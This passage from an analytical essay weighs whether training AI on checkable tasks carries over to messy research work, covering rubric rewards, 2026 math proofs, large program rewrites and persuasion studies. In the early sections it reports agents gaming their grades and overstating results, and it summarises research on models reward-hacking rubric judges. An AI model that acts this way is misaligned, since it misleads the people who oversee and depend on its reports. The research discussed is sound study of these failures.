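| Gaming the grade | Copied answers (Fei and colleagues) and tricks near the finish line (METR) | No significant cases (Kirgis and colleagues), but frequent overstatement (Fei and colleagues) |

Messiness clearly isn't why agents stop early. They did so on both kinds of task, and METR's software could prevent it by prompting the agent to continue. But more work doesn't guarantee a better result. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used only 2% of its computing time, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used nearly all of theirs.

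Agents game their grades mainly on clean tasks. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn from data how to solve a type of equation. It found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that without looking at the data. Newer models may cheat less. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Agents misread results partly because they lack ability. Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements on the same noisy task where Claude Opus 4.1 found none. The mistake is also easier to discover when the task has a score, because anyone can repeat the measurement. But when an agent concludes from a few artificial datasets that a problem has no solution, repeating its experiments won't reveal the error, so somebody has to recognise that it ran the wrong ones.

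The objection from messy tasks is strongest for choosing what evidence would answer a question and for knowing when to abandon an approach. With a score, an agent can try something different and see at once whether it works better. The agents writing for NeurIPS knew that their papers were inadequate, but they had no way to tell which other approach would succeed. Fei and colleagues similarly point out that agent software could reject a report until the agent had fixed a flaw it had admitted, but couldn't flag a hypothesis that the agent had never considered.

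The comparison is still indirect, because the studies used different models, tasks and budgets. Even Fei and colleagues, who used both open-ended and scored tasks, don't compare the results, because the two sets of tasks differ in scientific field and type of discovery.

Kirgis and colleagues think developers could perhaps reduce these weaknesses by using AI reviews as a training score, because their AI reviewers criticised the papers more competently than the agents wrote them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as competent.

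## Whether training on checkable tasks improves messy ones

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and the research skills that agents lack most, such as identifying what evidence would settle a question, are hard to score. Developers can train a model on research tasks that do have scores and rely on the skill transferring to those that don't. They can also build a substitute score from written criteria or another model's ratings.

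### The proposed route

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt and Patel worked through how a company might train an imaginary future model, GPT-7.5, to do AI research:

1. The company builds a large number of small research tasks with automatic scores. Besides finding planted bugs and training tiny models faster, GPT-7.5 might have to train an image classifier, or build a model that improves each time it plays the same video game. The score depends only on the result, so GPT-7.5 can use any method.
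2. The company adds tasks closer to real research, such as short fine-tuning runs on a large model. It also looks back at experiments GPT-7.5 ran as part of its actual work and rewards the successful ones.
3. Reinforcement learning on all these tasks produces GPT-8, a much better researcher.
4. GPT-8 helps to develop GPT-9, which includes decisions about training runs far larger than any it practised on.

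The reader who replied to Lambert's Interconnects article suggested another kind of task, predicting the results of training runs. A grader only has to wait for the run to finish and check the prediction against the result.

The route could fail at any of these steps. The small tasks might have loopholes. They might also take too long to run, since a model needs a huge number of attempts and each attempt involves training another model. GPT-7.5 might learn tricks that work only on small tasks. Or it might become an excellent researcher when it gets a hundred tries at something but remain a poor one with only three.

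Greenblatt considers the last step the most doubtful. In a post for Redwood Research, he concedes that developers usually can't let an AI use as much computing power in training as it will use in its real work. But he thinks they can get partway to that amount, and that learning to use more might not be hard.

### Learning from miniature research tasks

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this route at Meta. They started with 60 tasks based on contests from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. Running a program on one of these tasks took an average of 196 seconds, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. AI agents therefore modeled 848 new tasks on the original 60, with only 50 to 200 data examples each, which reduced the average to 14 seconds.

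The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on the miniature tasks and tested them on 22 real Kaggle competitions that were not among the original 60. The table shows the number of competitions in which each model did well enough for a medal. For comparison, it includes models trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the original 60 tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Imitation of Claude | Reinforcement learning on miniature tasks |
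|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of medals at every model size, but only by one to three, so luck could account for much of the difference. The two larger models also tried the competitions with two other kinds of agent software. Reinforcement learning increased their medal counts in three of the four combinations of model and software, but did not in the fourth, which used the 30-billion-parameter model.

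The experiment is good evidence that practice on datasets of about a hundred examples can help with full-sized ones, and the route depends on this kind of transfer. But the test tasks had automatic scores, someone else had chosen the problem, and the miniature tasks came from the same kind of contest as the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent trained this way would get better at choosing a question or interpreting an odd result.

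AI can also build such tasks with no human help. In *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, found public data for them, and wrote the starting code and the scoring program. After automatic checks and repairs, 555 tasks worked. Not all were easy, since GPT-5 never improved on the starting code in 195 of them. Small Qwen3 models trained to imitate GPT-5's better attempts then scored 5.7% to 9.1% higher on MLGym, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks. The automatic check confirmed only that each task ran and produced a score, so some of the 555 may have been poor training tasks.

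### Training on one subject and testing on another

In most controlled experiments on transfer, researchers train a small open model on mathematics or code and test it on something else. The model usually improves, though unevenly.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average scores on logic puzzles from 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made the models worse at coding. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-4B hardly improved at logic or puzzles without training on them directly, though it improved at mathematics whichever of four subjects it trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, but also the hardest to improve by training on other subjects. Which subjects help which others seems to depend on the model and the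 test.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for some of this unevenness. Training on other subjects improved models most at mathematics, code and science, and little at logic, simulation and work with tables. Pretraining covers a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning may bring out this knowledge even if the practice problems come from elsewhere. But even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped much less on the harder benchmarks.

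If this explanation is right, research judgement may transfer poorly. Cai and colleagues point out that published papers and code leave out the failed experiments and the debugging. Even a model that has read every machine learning paper has seen few records of a researcher deciding to give up on an idea.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Most improved, but a seven-billion-parameter model's score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it trained on BabyAI, a game about following simple instructions.

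Greenblatt's plan relies on a wide range of tasks, and some evidence suggests that variety helps. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial coding problems of four kinds improved more at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real problems from coding contests. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents' skills carried over better from environments that contained a lot of information and required complex planning. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw also helped. Developers may therefore be able to improve transfer by making checkable tasks a little messier.

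General strategies seem to carry over to new subjects more easily than the skill of applying them. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models that practised on artificial tasks learned strategies that also worked in mathematics, but they still needed practice in mathematics to carry out the steps reliably. By analogy, an AI might learn from other subjects to test its assumptions early, but would have to do machine learning research to find out which assumptions usually fail.

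### From exact answers to open-ended ones

Nearly all of these tests have right answers, so they provide little evidence about messy work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two kinds of task directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests. A reward model, trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer, scored the chat responses. The training was otherwise the same.

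The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and the percentage of comparisons won on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation. On the conversation benchmarks, an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
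| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation. On AlpacaEval, the improvement was 45% as large as the one from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored about the same in conversation as the mathematics-trained model, so it still fell short of chat training. The researchers found a similar pattern with a model twice as large.

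These results partly support both sides. Training on checkable tasks improved performance on open-ended ones, but that performance levelled off well below what direct training achieved. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Developers can also combine the two. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat did better on both MATH500 and Arena-Hard than models trained on only one of them.

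The experiment is still far from AI research, since the models were small and gave single answers instead of working on long projects. The untrained model had also never learned to act as an assistant, so part of its improvement may have come from simply learning to give a complete answer.

### Scoring with rubrics and judges

If messy skills improve most when they have their own score, progress on them depends heavily on how good a score developers can make. A common method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming a certain warning sign and advising the patient to see a doctor. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a checkable task is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct.

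This can work well. In 70.5% of comparisons in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's. The method also improved scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by 14.6%, and larger models gained more. It needed neither human ratings nor a stronger model to learn from. However, it is meant for tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one. That probably includes noticing that a paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, but it may not include coming up with research ideas, because even experts struggle to recognise the few that matter.

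The main danger is that the model learns to get credit from the judge without meeting the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for mentioning the right topic without making the right claim.

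A better judge helped a lot. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the stronger models rejected only 15% to 21% of the new credits, and the share did not grow during training. But a better judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. The three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

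Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list all the ways it could go wrong. Rubrics for research papers could have the same weakness. A criterion that rewards discussing limitations, for example, would have encouraged the agents in the NeurIPS experiment to add even more caveats.

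Developers can reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria during training. It also describes a warning sign, when a stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores keep rising. Checking for this requires a better judge than the one used in training, which a company training its most capable model may not have.

### Training taste on citations

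Developers can score some messy judgements against existing records, such as citation counts. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had received many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper using the titles and abstracts.

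The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of the much larger GPT-5.4. It rose almost as much on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training data. The researchers then used models trained this way as judges to train other models to propose research ideas. Evaluators rated the ideas these models proposed after training as more promising than the ones they had proposed before.

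Models can therefore learn at least part of taste from citations, without experts having to score each paper. But citations also reflect fashion, and a model can predict that a popular topic will attract attention even if it can't predict whether an idea will work. A company would care more about whether an idea improves its models. It could train a model to predict this from its own records of past experiments, although it has far fewer of these than there are papers.

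Untrained taste still looks weak by one measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature available up to 2025 in four research areas and asked them for proposals. It then compared the proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. They chose the same problems and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. The measure is harsh, because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

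### Two readings of the progress since GPT-4

On the podcast, Greenblatt argued that transfer already works in practice. AI may still be worse than professionals at many hard-to-check tasks, but he struggles to name one where Claude Mythos 5 isn't far better than GPT-4. He also guesses that a random sample of the tasks used to train Mythos would look very different from what people use it for. If so, transfer and a small amount of realistic training data already make up for most of the difference.

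In his Interconnects article, Lambert draws the opposite conclusion from a similar history. He argues that AI improves in the areas companies work on, and seldom by accident. For popular benchmarks, companies don't train on the actual questions, but they may pay up to millions of dollars for data that looks almost identical. Rapid improvement on one benchmark after another could then mean that companies have taught their models many separate skills rather than made them better at everything.

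We can't tell from the historical record which of these readings is right. Since GPT-4, companies have trained on more checkable tasks, but they have also collected more human ratings, improved pretraining and used more computing power, and any of these could explain better essays. The experiment by Yin and colleagues separates some of these causes, and its result lies between the two readings.

### How much progress depends on human experts

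Patel makes a more specific version of Lambert's argument. A multibillion-dollar industry now pays experts in programming, law and other fields to write worked examples and build practice tasks. If their work is the main reason AI has improved, an automated laboratory would need experts for each new skill, and faster AI would not make those experts work faster.

Greenblatt replied that expert data has not been hugely important for AI research. He thinks that having only a quarter of the current amount would make little difference. In his view, practice tasks are much better than in 2024 mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and because AI does much of the work.

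Patel pointed to a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Greenblatt guessed in reply that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data, which would make computing power look like the more important driver. Patel objected that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of the world's economic output, yet the economy would stop without it.

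The oil example shows that a share of spending can't settle the dispute, because the share depends on how much of something companies buy and at what price, not on what would happen without it. By the same reasoning, as Greenblatt pointed out, a high price for one company doesn't show that expert data is the main cause of progress.

Patel and Greenblatt were also talking about different changes. Patel's example was that improving GPT-3.5 at coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without any human experts, while Greenblatt's claim is about having less expert data than companies have now. Both could be right if a model learns the most from the first examples in a field and little from later ones.

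The smaller change may be more relevant to an intelligence explosion. If AI progress became five times faster while experts produced data at the same rate, each step of progress would come with a fifth as much new expert data. That is slightly less than the quarter Greenblatt thinks would be enough, though an explosion would also require skills for which no expert data exists yet.

To help settle the question, Greenblatt suggested having Mythos 5 build two training programmes and comparing them. One would use today's methods and very few experts, and the other would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. The hundreds of research tasks that GPT-5 built without human help give his view some support. But GPT-5 had learned from human experts, so this doesn't show how far AI could have come without those experts.

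### Why taste improves more slowly

Greenblatt's own observations about taste count against the most optimistic view of transfer. In his April post for Redwood Research, he wrote that taste has improved slowly mainly because pretraining has progressed slowly. Reinforcement learning can also improve taste, but he thinks it does so mostly in the field the model trains on, because taste doesn't yet carry over very well between fields.

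The AI's poor taste was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. It made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having the AI do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of work of little value. That is practical when the experiments are small, but not when each one uses a large share of a company's chips.

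By August he was more hopeful about transfer. He expected AI to improve at every kind of mental work, though less in fields far from its training. He thought it could already do machine learning research about as well as a mediocre researcher, but added that mediocre researchers are not much help.

If he is right about taste, training on mathematics and ordinary programming won't be enough, and companies will have to train AI on AI research itself. This seems feasible for small experiments like those of Jaffe and Sherburn, where the leading models have recently improved fast. Taste in very large experiments is harder to train and measure, because each company has run only a few of them.

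## What mathematics, programming and other fields show

AI's most striking successes of 2026 were outside AI research. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and rewrote a program of half a million lines in 11 days. Such results are evidence about the feedback loop only to the extent that the work resembles AI research.

### When another field is good evidence

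Five properties of a field seem to matter most to how fast AI advances in it. The first is how much effort it takes to check a result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses this to explain why AI has advanced fast in parts of mathematics and computation, while open-ended theory still needs a lot of expert checking. The second is whether partial progress is visible, so that a researcher or a training procedure can select near misses over hopeless attempts. The third is whether the field advances mostly by combining known ideas or needs new concepts. The fourth is how much it relies on physical experiments, which take time that faster thinking can't shorten. The fifth is how many recorded examples it has for models to learn from.

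The table applies these properties to AI research and to the other kinds of work discussed below. The entries are rough judgements.

| Work | Cost of checking | Partial progress | New concepts | Physical experiments | Recorded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research with small experiments | Low | Usually visible | Few | None | Many papers, few records of failures |
| Choosing what goes into a very large training run | Very high | Hard to interpret | Disputed | None, but a run takes months | Very few |
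| Proving a stated theorem | Low in a proof-checking language, high in prose | Sometimes visible | From none to many | None | Centuries of proofs |
| Rewriting an existing program | Low | Visible | None | None | A vast amount of code |
| Solving an old cipher | Low if the message is long | Often visible | Few | None | Some |
| Persuading someone in one conversation | Moderate | Visible | Few | None, but it needs people | A vast amount of argument |
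| Laboratory science | High | Varies | Varies | Many | Many papers, few records of failures |

AI research that uses small experiments resembles mathematics and programming. Research that needs very large training runs is closer to laboratory science, because each run is slow and a company can afford only a few.

### Mathematical results in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid can have slightly more than n such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If the largest possible number of pairs is n^(1+e), the conjecture is that e shrinks towards zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with larger and larger sets of points for which e stays above a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof in *Remarks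 on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their proof that number is about 6 × 10^−38, which is enough because any fixed number above zero disproves the conjecture.

By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if it meets a simple condition. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

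Famous successes are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the amount of human help. First Proof, an independent project, avoids some of this bias. Its second test used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never posted online. Experts graded the answers of four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

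In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model mostly received a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Unusually, the number of problems OpenAI gave the model is also public. It was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

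The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the points at which the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some trivial ones. This implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed this one by the next day.

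People played a larger part in this proof than in most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what AI can do with an expert's guidance, and it is unclear how much of the strategy came from Claude.

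### New answers and new theory

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Patel objected that AI had produced many specific results in mathematics but no impressive new theory like topology or group theory. Greenblatt replied that AI was already producing very small pieces of theory, such as an interesting construction or a slightly different way of thinking about a problem. He considered the founding of group theory one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, and thought AI was still advancing along a continuum from those small pieces to work of that kind.

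Two nineteenth-century results illustrate Patel's point. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that explained which equations can be solved this way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

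The famous AI results of 2026 all answered questions that people had posed. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture relied mainly on known ideas from number theory. Its construction uses number fields, number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Earlier work had counted the relevant numbers within one fixed field. One new step in the AI proof was to use a sequence of fields whose complexity grows without limit. Alon and colleagues mention that mathematicians had already used similar sequences to design codes and pack spheres.

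The model's written reasoning contains a small change of viewpoint. It starts with the possibility that an algebraic description of a good arrangement is enormously complex, then treats that complexity as a possible source of counterexamples rather than just a nuisance. This change looks like one of Greenblatt's small pieces of theory. But most experts probably believed the conjecture was true, so one reason nobody had found the construction may be that few people were looking for it.

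AI has also solved major problems by following routes experts had already suggested. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the proof follows one of the expected paths. It computes an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact solution lies nearby.

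In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls that Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. From a first look at the proof, Tao thinks it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields.

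*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate uses several kinds of advanced number theory to show that a certain sum over prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some very long ranges. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would push the sum past this limit, so there can be none there. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

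This could be the new connection Tao had in mind, which would make it more than a routine combination of known results. Williams thinks it is too early to tell. The length of the original proof doesn't show how deep it is, because five days later a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the checks that both versions passed. Rubinstein's readable guide to the argument, also written with AI, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still depended on 13 statements that it didn't prove but took from the Lean version or left for later.

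Some philosophers and mathematicians dismiss proofs of this kind. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but the feedback loop can work without human insight. An AI company can use a training method that reliably produces better models even if nobody knows why it works.

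A lack of theory could still slow the loop indirectly. Tao observes that AI tools succeed in mathematics because they were trained on theories that people spent centuries simplifying and organising. If AI produces unorganised results faster than anyone can digest them, later discoveries may become harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) provides a little evidence that AI organises knowledge differently from people. In its comparison based on Euclid's *Elements*, AI tended to build proofs from basic tools when it could have cited later, more established results.

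Nobody has a good test of whether AI can build theories. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) says that finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions is at least as important as proving things, but it offers no concrete proposal for measuring this. So the fact that AI has not produced a counterpart to group theory is only weak evidence about whether it can. AI may lack the ability, or the reason may be that almost everyone has asked it for proofs rather than theories.

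### Whether the proofs went beyond the training data

The answers to these problems were not in the models' training data, because the solutions to First Proof's problems had never appeared online and the other problems had not been solved. This shows that AI can do more than reproduce what people have already written.

The objection from messy tasks is about whether AI can do kinds of work for which developers have no good practice tasks. Models can practise proving stated theorems on a huge scale, because the problems are precise, the techniques are in the literature, and a program such as Lean can check the answers. An open conjecture is much harder than a training problem, but success still means finding a correct proof.

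None of the famous results tested whether an AI could choose the question, invent the definitions and decide whether the result mattered. A mathematical project that required all three would be a better test, and would resemble the two open questions on which agents wrote weak NeurIPS papers.

### Whether machine learning should be easier

Greenblatt has argued that machine learning is shallower than mathematics and that partial progress in it is easier to see. This suggests that AI good enough for the hardest mathematics should be able to do AI research. The Riemann proof, three months later, strengthens one part of this argument, because conceptual difficulty alone no longer looks like much of an obstacle for AI, at least when an expert guides it.

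Greenblatt also said that in mathematics there is often no easy way to see how close an attempt is to success. But Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie at most 3/8 away from the critical line. Mathematicians had long known only that the distance is at most 1/2, so even this problem had a measurable partial result. The difference between the two fields may be smaller than Greenblatt suggested, though a better bound doesn't always lead towards a complete proof.

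The results of the NeurIPS trial also count against the comparison. Its questions were far less deep than the Riemann hypothesis, and the agents still did badly. They had to decide what evidence would answer each question, while in mathematics the statement of a theorem determines what counts as an answer. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so important because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition. Machine learning has benchmarks and small experiments, which are much less conclusive, so a shallow field like machine learning could be harder for AI than a deep one like mathematics.

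Failed attempts are also less expensive in mathematics than in very large AI training runs. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems and keep the 9% of results that were worth releasing. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing needed to find the solutions for ten results OpenAI released earlier cost roughly $2,000 in total. Suppose an AI's ideas for improving a model also worked 9% of the time, independently of each other. The AI would almost certainly find at least one that worked if it could run 100 small experiments, but would have only about a 25% chance with three very large runs.

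AI might supply some of the missing checks itself. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A human expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had contacted Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Nobody had translated the draft into Lean, so the models were criticising ordinary mathematical prose, which is closer to reviewing a research paper than to checking code. However, the agents in the NeurIPS trial also had competent AI reviewers and failed to use their criticism effectively.

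Predictions about what AI cannot do in mathematics have a poor record. Shortly before the proof, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a group of experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. Williams, who reports both forecasts, still thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI research needs special human insight, but they aren't evidence of how AI will do where it cannot check its answers.

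### Rewriting very large programs

Programming offers the clearest examples of AI completing very long projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, used AI to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

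These projects are long, but they aren't very messy. The old program's behaviour serves as a test for the new one, so this is the kind of easily checked work for which Greenblatt estimated such a long time horizon. Engineers can also translate the program in pieces, and a longer program has more pieces but not necessarily harder ones.

The rewrites also show a limit to how much such work speeds up a project. The engineer estimated that GitHub's rewrite took between a seventh and a third of the usual time. It saved more labour than time, because one engineer did most of what would have occupied a team. But the project still took several months, even though it suited AI unusually well.

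An AI company could use the same approach to move its training code to new hardware or replace old internal tools. It works less well for changes meant to make a model learn differently, because the old system no longer shows what the correct result is and the company has to train a model to find out.

### Ciphers and persuasion

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) reported that the engineer Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

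Breaking an old cipher looks like a messy task because the codebreaker may not know the method or even the language, the writer may have made mistakes, and nobody has the answer. But a solution that turns a long message into sensible text is very unlikely to be wrong. A partly correct solution often produces recognisable words, which help to find the rest. An AI can therefore test many guesses without human help. This check is weaker for very short messages, because several solutions may produce readable text.

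AI has also done well at persuasion, which seems harder still because it has no right answer and depends on what each listener already believes. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

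This is good evidence that a task can be messy for the person doing it and still give plenty of feedback. A researcher can measure opinions before and after a conversation, or count the money someone gives. Conversations are short, and the researcher can repeat the experiment with thousands of people. No single result is reliable, but the average shows which approach works better. Reinforcement learning can use such a noisy score if there are enough attempts.

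The result doesn't establish that AI became persuasive by practising on such scores. It may have learned mainly from the enormous amount of human argument in its pretraining data, or the skill may have transferred from other training. The second explanation would better support the case for an explosion, because it would mean a messy skill can improve without its own practice tasks.

An attempt at persuasion can be repeated thousands of times and the results averaged, but a company can't do this when choosing what goes into a very large training run. Political strategy over several years can't be repeated this way either, even though it consists largely of persuading people. The number of useful attempts seems to matter more than whether a task involves people or has a single right answer.

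### Where experiments are slow

Scientists in many fields already use AI heavily, and some have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

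The survey results are scientists' own impressions, and a larger backlog isn't necessarily bad. Someone with 50 ideas can pick a better one to test than someone with five, provided they can tell which are promising. But if AI adds mostly mediocre ideas, scientists have to spend more time sorting them. The results therefore fit the view that judgement becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate.

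AI research could develop the same kind of backlog, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once. An AI company is still better placed than a biologist waiting for cells to grow, because more efficient software lets it run more experiments on the same chips.

METR compared AI's time horizons across fields and found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousandth as long as another's would need ten doublings to reach the other field's current level. That would take almost six years at seven months per doubling, or three years at 3.6 months.

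On this evidence, AI is still improving in the fields where it lags, which favours the view that messy work delays AI without stopping it. But METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, and a trend that holds across many measurable fields may not hold for work that is hard to measure. Nobody has plotted such a trend for decisions about large training runs.

### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed at which its effects spread to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

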